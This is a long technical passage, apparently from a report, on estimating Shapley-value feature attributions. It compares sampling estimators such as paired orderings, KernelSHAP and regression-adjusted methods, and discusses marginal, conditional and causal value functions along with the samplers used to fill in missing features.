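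Jansma also measured the gain in a simplified climate model with 14 factors, including carbon dioxide, methane and volcanic activity. The attributions divided among these factors the 141.3 degree-years of warming above 2°C that accumulated by 2100 in a high-emissions scenario. Exact attributions took 16,384 runs of the model. Over 200 repetitions, 25 independent orderings used a median of 292 runs and had a median error of 4.76 degree-years for the worst-estimated factor. With 50 orderings in reversed pairs, the median number of runs was 546 and the median error fell to 0.52. Doubling the number of independent orderings would have reduced the error only to about 3.4, so pairing accounts for most of the improvement.

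The exactness result treats v as known. When each walk starts from a random instance y, a pair of walks from the same y can at best give exact attributions relative to that y, and we still have to average over instances. In the running example, the contribution of feature 1 is 2 − y₁ in both directions, so the reverse walk adds no information, and it would be better to use those model calls on a new instance. Pairing is worthwhile when most of the variance comes from the orderings.

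Pairing also changes how we estimate the error, because the two orderings in a pair are not independent. We therefore treat each pair's average as one draw and compute s from those averages. Mayer and Wüthrich show that the estimates are asymptotically normal when the pairs are independent. In a game with four features, the theoretical standard deviation closely matched the spread of 1,000 repeated estimates with as few as 256 pairs. This supports the normal approximation in a small, smooth game, but it does not answer Maleki and colleagues' objection in general.

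Another result in Mayer and Wüthrich's paper, additive recovery, applies when v is a sum of functions of disjoint groups of features. Any single ordering then gives the correct total for each group. If the features of one group interact at most two at a time, one reversed pair gives each of them its exact attribution, however complicated the other groups are. In an example with five features, one pair gave the first two their exact values of −0.8153 and −0.1830. The other three interact in more complicated ways, and their estimates were −1.5522, 1.4810 and 0.3431, against true values of −1.1116, 0.5998 and 0.7837. Both sets sum to 0.2719.

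### Stratifying by position

A random sample of orderings may place a feature near the end too often or too rarely. Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing how many draws come from each position. A feature is equally likely to occupy any of the d positions, so its Shapley value is the plain average of its mean contributions at positions 1 to d. We estimate each of these means separately and then average them.

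Sampling each position separately removes the variance that comes from differences between positions. In the product of ten features, a feature always contributes 0 in the first nine positions and 1 in the last. Averaging one draw from each position therefore gives exactly 1/10, while 20 ordinary random orderings have a 12% chance of giving 0.

When contributions also vary within a position, the best allocation makes the number of draws at each position proportional to the standard deviation of its contributions. We don't know these standard deviations in advance, so we have to use some of the draws to estimate them. Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues (2017) refined the group's 2009 method in this way in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, and reported gains of around 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case.

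But each of the d features has d positions, which makes d² strata, and the 2017 method needs at least 2d² samples. With 107 features, that is almost 23,000 samples before any refinement. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues left the method out of their tests on data sets with 90 and 107 features. On the other data sets, reversed pairs were more accurate than the 2017 method.

Shapley's formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. Maleki and colleagues, who had already proposed grouping coalitions by size, weight each size by the number of coalitions it contains, so code that follows their formula estimates the Banzhaf value instead of the Shapley value.

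### Spreading orderings evenly

An ordering and its reverse are as far apart as two orderings can be, but successive pairs are still random and may resemble each other. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods spread the whole sample evenly. Mitchell and colleagues developed several such methods for orderings, measuring the distance between two orderings as the number of feature pairs whose order differs between them.

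Kernel herding builds the sample one ordering at a time, looking for the ordering least similar to those already chosen. There are too many orderings to check them all, so the program draws 25 random candidates and keeps the least similar one. Under suitable conditions, the error decreases in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m. A related method, sequential Bayesian quadrature, gives the orderings unequal weights in the average.

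The other two methods use geometry. Sorting any list of d different numbers gives an ordering, so each point on a sphere in d − 1 dimensions can be matched to an ordering. Opposite points correspond to reversed orderings. The orthogonal spherical codes method picks d − 1 random directions at right angles to one another and uses both ends of each, which gives 2(d − 1) orderings and extends pairing to larger sets. Sobol permutations start from a Sobol sequence, a standard list of evenly spaced points in a cube, and map it onto the sphere and then to orderings.

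Mitchell and colleagues score a set of orderings by its discrepancy, which measures how unevenly it covers the space of all orderings. The error of an estimate is at most the discrepancy times a number that depends on the game. These are their averages for 1,000 orderings:

| Method | Discrepancy, 10 features | Discrepancy, 200 features | Seconds to generate, 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed pairs | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
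| Orthogonal codes | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.56 |
| Sobol permutations | 0.018 | 0.023 | 2.0 |
| Kernel herding | 0.013 | 0.026 | 242.5 |

With ten features, kernel herding halves the upper limit on the error compared with reversed pairs. With 200 features, this advantage almost disappears and generating the orderings takes four minutes.

The errors in actual attributions follow a similar pattern. Mitchell and colleagues explained boosted-tree models on six tabular data sets, where they could compute the exact values, and repeated each test 25 times. Kernel herding and Bayesian quadrature did well on data sets with eight and ten features but were worse than reversed pairs on those with 90 and 107. Sobol permutations had larger mean squared errors than reversed pairs on four of the six data sets. Orthogonal codes were about as accurate as reversed pairs with few orderings and more accurate on all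 six data sets as the number grew. The team also explained an image classifier's output for eight photographs, each divided into 256 tiles, using 100 orderings per photograph. Sobol permutations had the lowest estimated error on every photograph, and the other new methods were not clearly better than reversed pairs.

For tabular models, orthogonal codes are a sensible choice when we can evaluate several full sets of 2(d − 1) orderings, and reversed pairs are a good default otherwise. The formula s/√m does not apply to these samples because their orderings depend on one another. With orthogonal codes, we can treat the average of each full set as one draw, but herding requires repeating the entire procedure several times and comparing the results.

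### KernelSHAP, per ordering and per evaluation

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, samples coalitions instead of orderings. It relies on the fact that Shapley values solve a regression problem. Suppose we approximate v(S) by v(∅) plus one number for each feature in S. The Shapley values are the numbers φ₁, …, φ_d that minimise

$$\sum_{S \ne \emptyset, N} \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} \Bigl(v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j\Bigr)^2$$

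subject to the condition that they sum to v(N) − v(∅). KernelSHAP draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights, evaluates v for each one, and solves the regression on the sample. Each v(S) then helps to estimate all d attributions, whereas in a walk it affects only two marginal contributions.

Mayer and Wüthrich compared permutation sampling with KernelSHAP, using pairing in both. In KernelSHAP, pairing means evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the features outside it. In a game with four features, the two methods were about equally accurate for the same number of pairs. In a game with ten features, pairs of orderings gave clearly smaller errors than the same number of pairs of coalitions. But a pair of orderings takes 20 evaluations of v, while a pair of coalitions takes two. For the same number of evaluations, KernelSHAP was more accurate.

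KernelSHAP is not strictly unbiased, because a small sample may leave its regression without a unique solution, although the bias was negligible in Mayer and Wüthrich's four-feature example. It also lacks additive recovery. In the five-feature example, 100 paired samples gave −0.8593 for the first feature, whereas one pair of orderings had given the exact value, −0.8153. Estimating its error is also less direct, because one has to allow for the regression. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) proposes bootstrap methods for a version that never draws the same coalition twice. These methods recompute the attributions from resampled coalitions.

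### Regression-adjusted and adaptive estimators

Later methods combine sampling with better regressions. Leverage SHAP chooses coalitions according to how strongly each could influence the fitted regression. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) uses a regression only as a first approximation. Its method evaluates v on a sample of coalitions, fits a simpler function g to the results, and computes the Shapley values of g exactly, which is fast if g is linear or a set of decision trees. It then estimates the Shapley values of the remainder, v − g, by sampling and adds the two. Because Shapley values are linear, the sum estimates the Shapley values of v, and if g fits well, the remainder is small. The estimate is unbiased if the coalitions used to estimate the remainder were not used to fit g.

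On eight data sets, the new estimators had errors up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP. The paper's plots show squared errors. If these ratios also compare squared errors, then in the 11-fold case permutation sampling's typical error is about 3.3 times larger, and it would need about 11 times as many evaluations to match the new estimators. The advantage depends on having enough evaluations to train the trees, and with few evaluations the tree version is less accurate than KernelSHAP.

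Two papers from 2026 help explain why pairing is so effective in regression methods. *PolySHAP* fits polynomials that include interactions, and proves that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions is equivalent to a regression that includes every interaction between two features. In any Shapley value, the weights of a coalition and its complement are equal and opposite, so only the difference v(S) − v(N \ S) matters. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* uses this to fit only the part of v that affects the attributions.

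*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact in an adaptive method. After each batch of evaluations, the method uses a statistical model of v to choose the next coalition and complement likely to most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the attributions. Even counting the computing time this choice takes, the method was on average more accurate than the best non-adaptive estimators when a single evaluation of v took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. Simpler methods remain competitive for small tree models, which return predictions far faster than that.

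Most of these comparisons count evaluations of v, which favours the regression methods when v is an average. In the tabular tests of *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, for example, each v(S) is an average over 50 background instances, so one evaluation takes 50 model calls. A walk through an ordering needs only one instance, so each step takes one model call. A fair comparison for a particular model would count model calls.

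The ranking of the estimators also depends on the game. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide a model's performance among its training examples, rather than a prediction among features. One test used these values to find examples with altered target values, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. With equal computing time, the median score was 0.962 for permutation sampling and 0.655 for KernelSHAP, compared with 0.963 for the exact values.

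## Choosing the distribution for the missing features

Drawing more orderings brings an estimate closer to the Shapley values of v, but v depends on how we fill in the missing features. In the running example, with f(x) = x₁, a correlation of 0.9 and the explained input (2, 1.5), only v({2}) is still unknown. Feature 2 adds v({2}) if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its attribution is v({2})/2, and feature 1 gets the remaining 2 − v({2})/2. The value of v({2}) is either 0 or 1.35, depending on the distribution we choose for feature 1.

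### Three value functions

Let S̄ be the set of missing features and X a random input from the data distribution. The marginal value function is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

where we draw the missing features without regard to the coalition's values. It gives the model's average output when we enter the coalition's values and let the other inputs vary as they usually do. In the running example, feature 1 has mean 0, so v({2}) = 0 and the attributions are (2, 0).

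The conditional value function is

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here we average only over cases that share the coalition's values. The result is the output we should expect if we knew only those values. Among cases with feature 2 equal to 1.5, feature 1 averages 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The attributions are then (1.325, 0.675), and feature 2, which the model doesn't use, receives about a third of the total.

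The interventional value function is

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

This is the average output we should expect if someone changed the coalition's features in the world and the change affected whatever depends on them. To compute it, we need to know which features cause which.

All three functions have the same value for the full and empty coalitions, so the attributions always add up to the same total, and only the way we divide it among the features changes.

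### Setting a value and observing it

Conditioning on a temperature of 25 degrees in Washington means observing it, which is evidence that it is summer. The do-operator means setting the temperature, and heating the city to 25 degrees in January would not make it summer.

The formal version starts from a causal model, which has an equation that computes each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines do(X = x) as replacing the equation for X with the constant x and keeping all the other equations. In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, this means deleting the arrows that point into X (*Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*, 2026). The remaining equations then give the distribution of the other variables.

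At least three causal models could have produced the data in the running example. In the table, U₁, U₂ and Z are independent standard normal variables, and Z is a hidden common cause.

| Causal model | Equation for feature 1 | Equation for feature 2 | v({2}) | Attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 causes feature 2 | X₁ = U₁ | X₂ = 0.9X₁ + 0.436U₂ | 0 | (2, 0) |
| Hidden common cause | X₁ = 0.949Z + 0.316U₁ | X₂ = 0.949Z + 0.316U₂ | 0 | (2, 0) |
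| Feature 2 causes feature 1 | X₁ = 0.9X₂ + 0.436U₁ | X₂ = U₂ | 1.35 | (1.325, 0.675) |

To find v({2}), we replace the equation for feature 2 with X₂ = 1.5. In the first two models, the equation for feature 1 does not include feature 2, so feature 1 keeps its mean of 0 and the attributions match the marginal ones. In the third model, feature 1 becomes 0.9 × 1.5 plus noise, so its mean is 1.35 and the attributions match the conditional ones.

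With more features, the interventional distribution can differ from both of the others. If there are no hidden common causes and no causal loops, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, give it as

$$p\bigl(X_{\bar S} \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr) = \prod_{j \in \bar S} p\bigl(X_j \mid \text{direct causes of } X_j\bigr)$$

where any direct cause that belongs to the coalition has its value in x. Fixing a feature therefore changes its effects but not its causes, whereas conditioning on it changes what we expect of both.

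All three causal models in the table give the same distribution of data, so we can't determine which is right from any amount of data on the two features. In Pearl's terms, the interventional mean is not identifiable without causal assumptions. We have to supply those assumptions or find a reason why they don't matter.

### The case for the marginal distribution

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a reason to draw the missing features from their marginal distribution. They distinguish the true features of a person or object from the inputs to the model. The true features may cause one another, but the inputs do not, because changing the age entered into the model leaves the other entries unchanged. When we explain a model, we are asking how its inputs cause its output, so fixing some of the inputs is an intervention on them.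 Under this intervention, do(X_S = x_S), the remaining inputs always keep their marginal joint distribution, regardless of the causal relations between the true features.

This argument also explains why many papers and software packages use "interventional" for what we call the marginal value function. In that usage, the interventions are on the model's inputs. In this report, "interventional" refers to interventions on the features themselves.

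Under the marginal choice, a null feature always receives zero. Janzing and colleagues show that the conditional choice lacks this property, using two binary features that are always equal, each value having probability 1/2, and a model that returns the first. If both features are 1, each receives a conditional attribution of 1/4, although the model never uses the second. Lundberg and Lee had defined v as a conditional expectation and used the marginal one only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal expectation is the right quantity, and that it is a mistake to try to improve on it with better conditional distributions.

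Their experiments add little to this argument. They explained linear models, took βᵢ(xᵢ − mean of feature i) as the correct attribution for feature i, and found that marginal attributions were closer to it than conditional ones. But this formula is exactly the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, so treating it as correct presupposes the conclusion the experiments were meant to support.

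The main objection to the marginal choice is that it relies on the model's output for unrealistic spliced inputs. Frye and colleagues call this a "garbage-in-garbage-out problem" and demonstrate it in a case where the correct explanation is known. They generated 10,000 data points, each with 20 noisy readings of a hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the points, the first five readings came from the opposite value, making those points outliers. A model learned to detect the outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to those five readings. Marginal attributions failed this test for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional attributions failed much less often. The marginal procedure creates new outliers when it splices readings of 0 with readings of 1, and the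 model's response to them distorts the attributions.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) takes the objection further with data on the diagonal of a square. By changing a model only away from the diagonal, we can give its marginal attributions at a given point any values we choose without altering any prediction on the data. We therefore can't learn anything from those attributions about how the model treats real cases, beyond the prediction itself.

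Defenders of the marginal choice reply that unrealistic inputs are sometimes the only way to learn what a model does. Body mass index and weight rise and fall together in real people, so to find out which of them a model uses, you have to change one without the other. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider this useful for debugging. I find the reply convincing for that purpose, but it does not help someone who wants to know how the model treats real people.

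Minorics and Blöbaum, who wrote the 2019 paper with a third researcher, later accepted part of the objection. In their work with Taufiq, they still hold that intervening is the correct way to fix a feature, but they now average only over inputs inside a realistic region Z.

### The case for the conditional distribution

Frye and colleagues start from the fact that different formulas can give the same predictions on all realistic inputs. Suppose the two features in the running example were always equal and the explained input were (2, 2). The models f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₂ would then give the same prediction for every input that could occur, but their marginal attributions would be (2, 0) and (0, 2). The conditional attributions would be (1, 1) for both models, because conditional attributions depend only on a model's predictions on realistic inputs.

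If the other features determine a person's sex, a developer who wants to hide a model's use of sex can replace it in the formula with an expression in those features. The new model treats men and women exactly as the old one did, but its marginal attribution for sex is zero. Frye and colleagues tried an approximate version of this on census data, training a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then training it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks made identical predictions for 98.5% of the data. In the second network, the marginal attribution for sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional attributions remained similar.

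If a classifier's output equals the true probability of an outcome y given all the features, then the conditional v(S) equals p(y | x_S), the probability given only the features in S. Each attribution then measures how much a feature helps to predict the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this with 1,024 random forests and found that each feature's average contribution to accuracy agreed with its conditional attribution in the single full model.

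The drawback is that null features receive credit, as feature 2 does in the running example. Chen, Janizek and colleagues illustrate this with health-survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. BMI was not an input, so its marginal attribution was zero. But when they included BMI among the features to explain, it received substantial conditional attributions, and the other features' conditional attributions shrank.

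Frye and colleagues answer that conditional attributions measure a model's dependence on the information in a feature, not on the feature's role in the formula. BMI carries information about waist circumference, so knowing BMI changes the prediction we should expect. This is helpful if the unused feature is a protected characteristic and the model may be relying on proxies for it. A drawback is that the attributions depend on which unused features we list. In the running example, feature 1 receives 2 if we list it alone and 1.325 if we also list feature 2, although the model and the prediction are the same.

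A practical difficulty is that each coalition requires its own conditional distribution, which we have to estimate from data.

### The case for real-world causes

Heskes and colleagues object to both of the other choices. People usually explain events by their causes, including indirect ones, and marginal attributions leave out indirect causes. Suppose the season affects the temperature, the temperature affects how many people rent bicycles, and a model predicts rentals from the temperature alone. The marginal attribution for the season is zero, although a change of season would change the prediction.

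They divide a feature's contribution into two parts. The direct effect is the change in average output when we replace the feature's random value with its value in x and keep the distribution of the other missing features fixed. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to the feature's new value. Marginal attributions contain only direct effects. In the running example, if feature 2 causes feature 1, feature 2's entire attribution of 0.675 is an indirect effect.

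Conditional attributions include indirect effects, but they also count correlations as indirect effects. For example, a genetic predisposition might cause both obesity and sleep apnoea. Treating one condition would then not change the other, yet conditional attributions would credit each with the other's effect on the prediction. The interventional choice avoids this, as the hidden common cause in the running example shows.

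Heskes and colleagues tested the idea on bicycle rentals in Washington. They compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 degrees, 10 October and 3 December, for which their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal attributions were almost the same for both days and went mainly to temperature. The interventional attributions were split between season and temperature, and they differed between the two days because 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. This explanation is more natural, but they did not test whether users found it more helpful.

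An earlier way to include causal knowledge was to keep the conditional distribution and use only orderings in which causes come before their effects. If feature 2 causes feature 1, the only such ordering is 2, 1, and the attributions become 0.65 for feature 1 and 1.35 for feature 2. Symmetry no longer holds, and the attributions can depend on causal links that have no strength. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature receives 1/4. If we declare that the first feature comes before the second, their attributions change to 0 and 1/2, even though the features remain independent.

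The usual objection to the interventional choice is that the causal graph is unknown. Chen, Covert and colleagues say this is true in the vast majority of applications, so they prefer the marginal and conditional choices. Heskes and colleagues argue that a partial causal order is enough. For the bicycle data, they put the long-term trend first, the seasonal variables second and the weather variables last. Within each group, the user only has to specify whether the remaining correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence.

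That is still a causal assumption, and it can determine the answer. *Causal SHAP* (2025) instead learns the graph from data using the PC algorithm, a standard method. This may work when enough features have informative patterns of independence, but it cannot in the running example, because all three causal models fit the data equally well.

The interventional choice doesn't guarantee realistic inputs either. If feature 1 causes feature 2 and we set feature 2 to 1.5, feature 1 keeps its original distribution, so we draw inputs such as (−1, 1.5) as often as under the marginal choice.

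### Weighting the output by its density

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes a fourth value function. Yeh and colleagues multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the input, so that outputs for improbable inputs count for little. With a fixed baseline x′ supplying the missing values, their value function is

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\,p(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

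A second version averages this product over random baselines. Yeh and colleagues prove that the fixed-baseline version is the only value function that satisfies a certain set of axioms. One axiom limits how much v can change when the model changes in low-density regions. Another requires that a feature irrelevant to both the model and the density have no effect on v.

They tested the method on a census model biased by sex, which they trained further to conceal the bias while keeping its predictions the same for more than 99% of test cases. The attribution for sex became negative under the marginal choice, fell by more than half under the conditional choice, and fell only slightly with density weighting. The conditional result qualifies Frye and colleagues' claim that conditional attributions resist such manipulation. Even a conditional average depends on the model's behaviour in a region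 with little data if the coalition's own values are rare.

But this robustness comes from explaining a different function. Yeh and colleagues note that their method is equivalent to applying ordinary baseline Shapley values to f(x)p(x), the prediction multiplied by the data density. The attributions therefore add up to the change in that product rather than the change in the prediction. Even a model that always returns 1 can have nonzero attributions, because the density varies.

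Taufiq and colleagues give an extreme example with two independent standard normal features and the model f(x) = exp(x₁²/2). The product is

$$f(x)\,p(x) = e^{x_1^2/2} \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

The model depends only on feature 1, but its output multiplied by the data density depends only on feature 2, so feature 1's density-weighted attribution is always zero.

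This model has an infinite average output, so its marginal and conditional attributions do not exist and we cannot use it to compare the methods. The milder model f(x) = exp(x₁²/4) has a finite average output but shows the same problem. For the explained input (2, 0) and the baseline (0, 0), moving feature 1 from 0 to 2 raises the output from 1 to 2.72 but lowers the product of output and density from 0.159 to 0.059, so feature 1 receives a negative attribution of −0.10.

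Yeh and colleagues' own image experiment fits this criticism. They removed the pixels with the highest attributions and measured the area under the curve of the remaining value, where a lower area means a better explanation. For the product f(x)p(x), their method scored 0.207, against 0.27 for baseline Shapley values. For the model's output alone, baseline Shapley values did better, scoring 0.504 against 0.549 for their method.

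### Matching the choice to the purpose

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that no choice of distribution is right in general, because some users want attributions that are true to the model and others want attributions that are true to the data. They tested one case of each.

In the first experiment, a model predicted whether loan applicants would default. For each applicant, the features were ranked by attribution, and up to ten of them were changed, one after another, to their average values. Following the marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional one, because the conditional ranking included features that the model hardly used. The test favours the marginal choice because it changes one input while leaving the others alone, whereas a real applicant who earned more might also borrow less. Still, it shows which entries in an application drive the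 bank's decision.

In the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to only one feature from a correlated group. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. But marginal attributions did similarly well with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional attributions took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the world may therefore do better to change the model than the value function.

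The marginal choice is the natural one for debugging a model or checking which inputs its formula uses. Conditional attributions are better for auditing whether a lender's model relies on proxies for race or sex, since marginal attributions can be zero for a characteristic that the model reconstructs from other features. Conditional attributions also suit research into which measurements help predict an outcome, if the model is accurate. Only the interventional choice addresses how a change in the world would affect the prediction, and the quality of its answer depends on the causal assumptions. Even if those assumptions are correct, a change that affects the prediction may leave the real outcome unaffected.

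In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that draws each missing feature independently of all the others, although it produces even more unrealistic inputs than the marginal choice.

Software may not use the value function that a user expects. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used program for tree models, default to the marginal value function, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional one as standard. Reports of Shapley attributions should therefore name the value function and, if it is interventional, the causal graph.

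## Drawing missing features from a conditional or causal distribution

The conditional and interventional distributions of the missing features change with the coalition, so a single instance y can no longer fill them in for a whole walk through an ordering. Each time a feature joins, we draw new values for all the features still missing and run the model on the result. If the sampler is correct, each output is an unbiased estimate of v for the current coalition, so the changes between successive outputs still average to the Shapley values. A walk still takes d + 1 model calls, and its contributions add up to the total change in output. But the contributions are noisier, because successive inputs no longer take their missing values from the same y.

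### The Gaussian formula

The simplest conditional sampler assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Given the coalition's values, the missing features are then also normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \mu_{\bar S} + B\,(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \text{covariance} = \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S \bar S}, \qquad \text{where } B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$$

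The matrix B contains the linear regression coefficients for predicting the missing features from the coalition's features. In its formula, Σ_SS is the part of Σ for the coalition's features, and Σ_S̄S holds the covariances between the missing features and the coalition's. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, estimate μ and Σ from the training data and use these formulas to draw the missing values.

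In the running example, if the coalition contains only feature 2, whose value is 1.5, then B is 0.9. Given that value, feature 1 has mean 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. We draw it as 1.35 + 0.436u, where u is a standard normal random number. With f(x) = x₁, the average output depends only on this mean. With f(x) = x₁², the average output is 1.35² + 0.19 = 2.01, whereas running the model once on the mean gives 1.82.

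Using the same u before and after a feature joins removes some of the extra noise. For the empty coalition, the draw for feature 1 is u. When feature 2 joins first, its contribution is therefore 1.35 − 0.564u, which has a standard deviation of 0.56, compared with 1.09 if separate random numbers were used.

The normal assumption often fails. The sampler may draw a negative income or 2.4 children, and it can't handle categories such as occupation unless we first turn them into numbers.

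### Copulas and nearest neighbours

A copula describes how features depend on one another, separately from the distribution of each feature. The Gaussian copula sampler keeps each feature's observed distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence. Aas and colleagues proposed it for Shapley values, and *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, includes it. The sampler has three steps:

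1. Replace each value with the normal score at the same percentile.
2. Draw the missing scores with the Gaussian formula.
3. Convert each drawn score back to the value at its percentile in the data.

For example, suppose a person's income is at the 93rd percentile, which has a normal score of 1.5, and the scores for income and spending have a correlation of 0.9. The missing score for spending then has mean 1.35. If we draw 1.35, which is the 91st percentile, we fill in the 91st percentile of spending in the data.

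*Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas* (2021) points out that the Gaussian copula method is flexible about each feature's distribution but restricts the dependence between features. If one feature is symmetric around zero and another is its absolute value, their normal scores are uncorrelated, so the Gaussian copula treats them as independent. Vine copulas can represent more complicated dependence.

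We can take the missing values from data rows that resemble the explained input x, which avoids choosing a formula for the conditional distribution. Aas and colleagues measure the distance D between the coalition's values in x and those in each row, allowing for the features' scales and correlations. Each row has weight exp(−D²/2σ²), where the bandwidth σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. They insert x's coalition values into the rows with the largest weights and take a weighted average of the model's outputs.

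In the running example with unlimited data, the method's estimate of v({2}) is 1.35/(1 + σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. At σ = 0.1 this is 1.34, close to the correct 1.35. At σ = 1 it is 0.675, and as σ grows it approaches the marginal value of 0. But a small bandwidth uses few rows. With 2,000 rows and σ = 0.1, the weights add up to the equivalent of only about 65 full rows, even though we are matching only one feature. Matching several features leaves very few close neighbours.

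Aas and colleagues therefore recommend using neighbours when the coalition has at most three features and the Gaussian formula or copula when it has more.

### Generative models

Machine-learning models can learn the conditional distributions with fewer assumptions. One method fits a decision tree that predicts the missing features from the coalition's features. To sample, we follow x's values down the tree to a leaf and copy the missing features from a random training row in that leaf. This works with both categorical and numerical features, but it needs a new tree for every coalition.

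A single variational autoencoder can be used to draw the missing features for any coalition. It has an encoder, which turns a data row into a distribution over short codes, and a decoder, which turns a code back into a row. Frye and colleagues add a second encoder that takes only the coalition's values as input. They train it to produce roughly the same distribution over codes as the first encoder produces from the full row. To sample, we draw a code from the second encoder's distribution, decode it and keep the values for the missing features.

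To check any of these samplers, we take held-out rows, keep the coalition's values, redraw the other features and compare the completed rows with the originals. If the sampler is correct, the two sets have the same joint distribution. In the running example, the completed rows should have a correlation of 0.9. Marginal draws give 0, and the nearest-neighbour method with σ = 1 gives about 0.5. Comparing one feature at a time would miss the error in the marginal draws, because they match each feature's distribution exactly.

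### Predicting v(S) without drawing values

Since the Shapley formula uses only the average output, we can estimate that average directly with a regression. For any guess c at the output given the coalition's values,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr) + \bigl(v_{\text{cond}}(S) - c\bigr)^2$$

The variance does not depend on c, so the best guess is the conditional value function, v(S). So a least-squares regression of the model's output on the coalition's features estimates v(S). In the running example, regressing x₁ on x₂ gives a slope of 0.9 and a prediction of 1.35 at x₂ = 1.5.

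Frye and colleagues train a single neural network, called a surrogate, for all coalitions. For each training row, they choose a random coalition, replace the features outside it with −1, which never occurs in their data, and train the surrogate to predict the original model's output on the complete row. We can then estimate v(S) with one call to the surrogate. The choice of orderings is then the only source of random error, so pairing each ordering with its reverse helps more. For the full coalition, we should still use f(x) so that the attributions add up to the actual prediction.

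We can instead fit a separate regression for each coalition. These regressions predict the output of the model we want to explain, whereas the model-retraining method predicts the real outcome. Both kinds of regression have to be refitted if the model we want to explain changes, but a sampler depends only on the data, so we can use it with any model trained on them. A regression also doesn't produce completed inputs, so we can't inspect them or discard unrealistic ones.

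Taufiq and colleagues object that training a surrogate is harder than training the original model. The surrogate has to learn the average output for every combination of missing features, and its errors directly affect the attributions.

### Scoring an estimate on held-out data

We can compare all these methods on real data without knowing the true v(S). Frye and colleagues take the squared difference between the model's output on a complete held-out row and the estimate of v(S) from that row's features in S, then average it over rows and coalitions. By the same argument as in the regression formula, this score is the squared error in v(S) plus a constant that is the same for every method.

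In the running example, the correct estimate for coalition {2} is 0.9x₂, which scores 0.19. It can't score 0 because feature 2 does not fully determine feature 1. The marginal estimate is always 0 and scores 1. The difference between the two scores, 0.81, is the marginal method's average squared error in v({2}).

The constant is usually unknown, so we can use the score to rank methods but not to measure how far the best one is from the truth. Frye and colleagues could calculate the constant for a survey of drug use with ten binary features, because enough people gave identical answers. The lowest possible score was 0.0436. The surrogate scored 0.0441, the autoencoder 0.0536 and marginal splicing 0.0634. The surrogate also scored better than the autoencoder on data about abalone, incomes and handwritten digits, and it needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for the same precision.

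Good scores for v(S) do not guarantee accurate attributions, because errors in different coalitions may cancel or add up. However, in simulations with known correct attributions, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) found that ranking methods by score gave a very similar order to ranking them by actual error.

### What the comparisons found

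Aas and colleagues tested their samplers on simulated data with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and a boosted-tree model. This table shows the average absolute error in the conditional attributions:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
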